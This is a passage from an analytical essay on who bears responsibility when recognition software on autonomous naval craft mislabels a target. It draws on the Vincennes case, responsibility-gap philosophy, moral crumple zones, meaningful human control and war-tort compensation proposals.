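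*Hencely* might not apply to deaths far from shore, because it concerned claims under the law of a US state and those deaths usually fall under federal maritime law. The California appeal court had held before *Koohi* that contractors can be protected from maritime claims too. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his *Hencely* dissent that contractors would defend themselves by blaming the military and demanding sensitive documents. A software supplier would probably do the same, by asking who set the threshold, what the operator saw and how the tracker performed in secret trials. The government could refuse to release much of that evidence, which might end the case before anyone established what went wrong.

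### What each route produced

| Route after the Vincennes shooting | Facts | Payment | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy inquiry | A second-by-second record of data, reports and commands | None | None, after the withdrawal of one censure |
| Iran's case at the International Court of Justice | The ship's position in Iranian waters | $61.8 million, by settlement | None |
| *Koohi v. United States* | No findings on the design of Aegis | None | None |

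The inquiry and the settlement depended on the US government's cooperation. The Navy held the tapes, and the United States could have kept contesting the court's jurisdiction instead of paying. Iran, as a state, could also press its claim for years, which the families of four fishermen could not do without their own government's help.

The case shows that a correct measurement does not help if the person deciding never sees it, and that a wrong label can remain after the signal that produced it has gone. Both lessons apply to recognition software. The transponder error resembles a fault in sensor fusion, where software attaches a genuine radio message to the wrong ship.

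The case does not show how often image recognition makes mistakes, because Aegis tracked objects without identifying them. Its crew misread accurate sensor data, whereas the operator of the USV would have correctly read a screen showing the software's mistake. Fogarty's remark that Rogers might have held his fire if he had relied on the system alone is a poor argument for letting software choose targets, because it concerned altitude and speed, which radar can measure, not whether an aircraft was civilian.

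An investigation of the USV strike would also start with less evidence. Fogarty had the ship's tapes and could question its crew. The USV would probably have destroyed its recordings when it hit the fishing boat, and with the radio link down, the operator could describe only a screen that had shown the fishing boat as the target.

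## Does autonomy leave some errors with no one responsible?

Some errors may leave nobody to blame, but probably fewer than the best-known argument on the subject implies. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine causes harm and no person had enough control or foresight to deserve the blame. When recognition software picks the wrong ship, people have usually made earlier decisions that an investigator can examine, such as where to send the boat and on what evidence.

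In a hypothetical case, a navy tests its software in the Baltic and records 300 independent encounters without a mistake, so it can be 95 percent confident that the error rate there is at most about 1 percent. In a later war, a commander sends explosive USVs running this software to a tropical strait, with orders to attack any missile boat inside a set area. The software labels a wooden cargo boat "missile boat" with a score of 0.91. Its training pictures included no boats of this local type. No operator reviews the label, and a USV attacks the boat, killing six sailors.

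### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued for the first three steps below. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war and added the last two.

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if that person had enough control over its cause and could have foreseen it.
2. Some harms caused by learning machines are beyond everyone's control and foresight.
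3. It is therefore unfair to blame anyone for those harms.
4. A way of fighting is wrong if it typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes.
5. Autonomous weapons have this effect, so it is wrong to use them.

Matthias starts from ordinary machines, where the manufacturer passes control to the user by supplying an operating manual. If a candle burns down a house, people blame the person who lit it, who knew what candles do, but if it explodes, they blame the manufacturer. Responsibility for a learning machine is harder to divide this way because neither the manufacturer nor the user knows everything it will do. The designers of a neural network can test it, but they cannot directly see what it has learned or list what it has missed. No engineer could have looked up whether the network in the strait could recognise the local cargo boat.

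Some machines also keep learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The lift has to try things out to improve, so its designer has to allow some mistakes. Matthias thinks society will not give up these machines and must find a way to deal with the gap in responsibility.

Sparrow draws a stricter conclusion because he thinks people owe their enemies a minimum of respect, which includes having someone answer for each death. He argues that none of the three candidates can fairly be held responsible. If the designers disclosed that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever uses it. The commander did not control a choice that the weapon made itself. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act outside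 their commanders' full control but are too young to bear full responsibility.

Sparrow's argument fits the strait case less well than it first appears. His main example is a robot aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who have surrendered, for reasons of its own, and he stipulates that there was no targeting error. The USV mislabelled a boat and had no reasons of its own. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray, and a USV that runs a fixed detector seems closer to those weapons than to his robot aircraft.

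The USV also learned nothing in the strait, because its connection strengths were frozen. The detector would give the same picture the same label in port and at sea. The only part of Matthias's case that still applies is that nobody can inspect the network's knowledge directly. His point about learning in use would apply only if the navy retrained the software during the mission.

Other philosophers reject the argument. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls it flawed and holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. Sparrow has since qualified his view, and in *Robots and respect* (2016) he sets out an ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting, at least in specific circumstances.

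### The legal version

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), written with a Harvard law clinic, makes a similar argument about the law. A fully autonomous weapon could attack civilians but could not have the intent that a war crime requires, and the people who launched it would usually lack that intent too. Command responsibility would not apply, because a machine without intent commits no crime for a commander to prevent or punish. Human Rights Watch concludes that states should ban such weapons.

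It also raises the question of whether one mistaken attack would put a commander on notice about that robot alone or about every robot with the same programming. For recognition software, the notice should cover every copy, because a second USV with the same network would probably mislabel the same type of cargo boat from the same angle. A commander who learned of the first attack and then launched the second USV could therefore no longer plead ignorance.

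The legal argument has a weakness in cases of mistaken identity. If a watch officer on a crewed ship had honestly mistaken the cargo boat for a missile boat and ordered the attack, the officer would also have lacked the intent for a war crime. Nobody faced trial after USS Vincennes shot down an airliner by mistake. Requiring a human to make the decision would therefore not make anyone criminally liable in such a case, but it would provide a witness who could explain what they saw and why they believed it was a missile boat. The six families might value that explanation more than a prosecution that was bound to fail.

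### A commander who accepted the risk

The simplest reply to the argument is that the commander is responsible because he or she knew the weapon could make mistakes and sent it anyway. Sparrow notes that armed forces prefer this answer and that people already apply it to artillery, where the officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. He objects that it is odd to treat a weapon sold as "smart" like a shell that may drift off course. But a navy can advertise a detector as more accurate than a person and still know it will sometimes be wrong.

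Matthias also argues, in a footnote, that a statistic such as "97 percent of lifts work almost perfectly" cannot settle who is responsible, because it is no guarantee against errors. This seems too quick. Gunners have only statistics about where their shells will land, yet people blame an officer who fires close to a village without need. The statistics cannot predict a particular hit, but they help to show whether it was reasonable to fire.

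The commander had the wrong statistics for the strait, because the bound of 1 percent came from tests in the Baltic and did not cover tropical waters with unfamiliar boats. Nobody could have foreseen that the software would confuse this particular boat with a missile boat. But a commander who knew where the tests had taken place could have foreseen that the software would make more mistakes in the strait, and realized that nobody knew how many more.

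### Blame along the chain

If the commander did not know this, others may share the blame. An engineer chose the training pictures, a test officer signed the report, a staff officer summarised it, and a planner set the area where the USVs could attack. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) describes a pilot who similarly depends on designers, inspectors and mechanics. The pilot must check the aircraft before taking off, and the designers must make that check possible. If the pilot could not have found the fault, the people who built or maintained the aircraft may be responsible.

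The difficulty with sharing is that each person may have done only a little wrong. Suppose four people each run a check that misses a certain kind of error 10 percent of the time, and that the checks are independent. The error gets through all four with probability

0.1<sup>4</sup> = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 cases. If one person grows careless and misses it half the time, the probability rises to 0.0005. If all four do, it rises to

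0.5<sup>4</sup> = 0.0625

or one in 16. One person's carelessness makes the error five times as likely, and the carelessness of all four makes it 625 times as likely. Each of them can say truthfully that the other three checks should have caught it.

Human Rights Watch expects operators and programmers to blame each other in this way, which would make a criminal case hard to prove. That is a practical problem rather than a gap in the philosophical sense, because all four people were careless and deserve some blame, even if no court could decide how much.

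### Accidents with and without software

Another reply is that nobody may be to blame, but that this is not new. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, people call it an accident, and society bears the cost through taxes or insurance. War has always produced accidents too. The missiles that hit the Atlantic Conveyor and the Jag Vivek contained no neural network, and nobody who could see the people aboard either ship had targeted them.

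Sparrow anticipates this reply. He grants that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but objects to a weapon that makes this the *typical* result. Whether recognition software does so depends on how navies use it. If they use it only where they have tested it, most of its mistakes will be of a kind that somebody measured and accepted. But deaths for which nobody is responsible could become routine if navies regularly use it in waters where they haven't tested it and nobody is required to check the test records.

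Repeated errors are also harder to call accidents. If the navy learns that its software confuses cargo boats with missile boats, then sends another USV to the same strait and kills another crew, the second attack results from the navy's decision to deploy the USV.

Finally, a state can pay for a harm even if no one was at fault. The families would then know who bears the loss, but not who, if anyone, did wrong. A navy could pay promptly and still leave the commander who ignored the test report in command.

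### Facts that would decide the case

The replies apply to different versions of the strait, so an investigator would have to establish what people knew before the launch.

| What the investigator finds | Who probably deserves blame |
|---|---|
| The commander knew that nobody had tested the software on the strait's boats, and could have sent a crewed ship instead | The commander |
| A staff summary called the software "99 percent accurate" and left out that the tests took place in the Baltic | The author of the summary, and the commander if a careful officer would have asked |
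| The supplier had seen its software mislabel similar boats and told nobody | The supplier's managers |
| Engineers installed a new version on the way to the strait without comparing it with the old one | Whoever released the new version |
| Tests in the strait had covered its usual boats and found a low error rate, and nobody had reason to expect this failure | Perhaps nobody |

In the first row's case, sending the USVs untested might have been justified if they were the only way to stop an enemy attack that was about to kill hundreds of people. The commander would still have to answer for that choice, but could have a good answer.

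Only the last row describes a responsibility gap, and even there, people chose to accept the measured error rate. A similar gap exists when a well-tested missile fails for an unknown reason. Autonomy worsens the problem mainly by making it harder to tell which row applies, because the network outputs a label without an explanation and the explosion usually destroys the recordings.

### Operators who absorb the blame

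In practice, people may find someone to blame whether or not that person deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage that followed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation.

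During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in the critical tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the plant running.

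Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots reacted wrongly. They had spent most of their recent careers watching automation fly the aircraft, and suddenly had to take over. Elish points out that regulators treat an autopilot as having worked correctly if it gives the pilot the required time to take control, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can be judged to have failed.

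A navy could create the same arrangement without meaning to. Suppose the USV in the strait had sent its doubtful contact to an operator who supervised ten boats and had 15 seconds to object. If the operator did nothing, the record would show that a person had received the query and let the attack go ahead. The operator would have had the authority to stop the attack but little chance of using it well in so short a time.

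Elish's most recent case involves recognition software. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona with her bicycle. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the software had misclassified the woman, and that automatic braking had been switched off while the car drove itself. The driver had been looking down before the crash. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

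Elish chose these cases to illustrate a pattern, so they do not show how often operators take undeserved blame. She studied public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability. The operators had also made real mistakes. The pattern has exceptions, such as the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, perhaps because the public did not hear of the accidents for almost two years, and by then investigators had traced the fault to the software.

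### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons without defining it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions.

The first condition, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call **tracking**, is that the system must respond to the facts and moral reasons that matter to the people behind it, and must keep doing so when circumstances change. They give the example of software that told wolves from huskies almost perfectly in its test pictures by looking for snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves. It would therefore have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A detector that recognises missile boats by their low grey hull has the same fault if it would give the same label to a low grey cargo boat. Tracking does not require perfection, since they accept that people must set a reasonable threshold of reliability for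 each purpose.

The second condition, **tracing**, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them to account for it. A drunk driver may be too impaired to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. In the same way, an investigator could trace the deaths in the strait to the decision to send the USVs there, provided someone understood at the time what that decision meant.

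Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having someone in the loop is not enough, because a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on controls very little. They also doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because few generals have the technical training to make the judgments needed before launching an autonomous weapon. These include whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff can switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could tamper with it.

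If the navy had applied these conditions, it would have had to ask before the launch whether anyone understood how the software would treat the strait's boats. No one did, so the navy would have kept the USVs in port or required them to get approval before attacking. The main objection to the conditions is that they are too loose to enforce. They set no figure for reliability and no test of understanding, so a navy that wants to launch can declare both conditions met. They would work better as a list of questions that a navy must answer in writing than as a legal rule on their own.

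### A named officer

A navy could also require one officer to sign for each deployment and accept responsibility for whatever the craft do. Champagne and Tonkens defend a version of this in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in war, but think he overlooked that a person of high enough standing could accept that responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check".

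Under such a rule, an officer who expects to answer for six deaths would have a strong reason to ask before the launch where the tests took place, and nobody could later claim that the decision was someone else's. The officer's rank matters because a senior officer can delay a mission or demand more tests, while a junior one may have to sign whatever they are given.

Sparrow objects that it is unjust to punish people for what they could not control, and agreeing in advance to take responsibility does not make an officer careless. If the supplier hid a fault, the officer is no more to blame for having signed. The rule could also turn the officer into one of Elish's crumple zones, shielding the supplier and the test office from blame. The fairest version would hold the officer responsible for the decision to launch and for the questions asked beforehand, and blame hidden faults on those who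 hid them.

### Records and independent inquiries

Compulsory records would help an investigator decide which row of the table applies. If navies had to keep test reports and orders along with the mission records described earlier, failing to keep them would be a breach that someone could answer for. After Flight 447 crashed, investigators couldn't establish the sequence of warnings and pilots' actions until they recovered the recorders from the seabed in 2011, two years later.

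The usual objection is that detailed records could reveal a weapon's weaknesses to an enemy. Records can also mislead investigators about who was at fault. A control station logs an operator's every command to the second, but there is no similar record of the meeting where officials decided to skip the tests in warm water. An investigator who works only from the mission log will tend to find the operator's mistakes. To be fair to the operator, the rule would also have to cover decisions about buying, testing and updating the software.

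Someone must then read the records, and a navy that investigates itself, as in the Vincennes case, has reasons to be lenient. In civil aviation, by contrast, accident investigators are separate from the airlines and the prosecutors, and they look for causes to prevent the next crash rather than to assign guilt. Witnesses can then speak more freely, and the findings may lead to design changes. After the incident in the strait, such a body could tell other users of the software not to use it near similar boats until the supplier had fixed it.

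Even an independent investigation can give an unbalanced account. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island recognised problems throughout the system, but still wrote that the equipment was good enough to have kept the accident minor if there had been no human failures. Elish mentions that Jerome Lederer, an aviation safety expert, wanted investigators to stop using "pilot error" as a single category and to record errors induced by an aircraft's design separately. Naval investigators could do the same for errors that a display or a short deadline had made likely.

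A larger obstacle is that few governments would let outsiders examine a secret weapon in wartime. Some might accept a standing body with security clearances that reports to the legislature rather than the navy. Because this kind of inquiry avoids assigning guilt, it would give the families an explanation but would not punish anyone. A navy would still need a separate disciplinary process.

### Payment without a crime

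Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, argued in her 2016 article *War Torts* that criminal law is the wrong way to handle most of these cases. A tort is a wrong for which the law requires compensation rather than punishment. She proposed making states liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, even if no individual acted with the intent or recklessness that a war crime requires. In a later article, she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks, whether or not they involved autonomous weapons.

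Under the wider version, the families in the strait case would need to show only that the navy's USV had killed the six sailors. They would avoid the hardest part of their claim, which is showing what the commander knew, how the network worked and whether an honest mistake breaches the law of war. Human Rights Watch discusses a similar no-fault scheme and compares it to the funds that compensate people injured by vaccines.

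It also raises three objections. Few governments would agree to such a scheme. Society accepts no-fault compensation for vaccine injuries because vaccines are so useful, and it is not clear that autonomous weapons deserve the same treatment. Above all, payment does not blame or punish anyone. The last objection is correct, but it shows only that compensation is not enough on its own. Even when nobody did wrong and there is nobody to punish, the families have still lost a relative and an income.

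Compensation may also be too low to change how a navy behaves. The 1996 settlement over the Iranian airliner paid at most $300,000 per victim. At that rate, six deaths would cost $1.8 million before inflation, which may be less than the price of the USV. A navy that considered only money might find it cheaper to pay for occasional mistakes than to test its software in every new strait. Higher payments would give it more reason to test, but would also make governments less willing to join the scheme.
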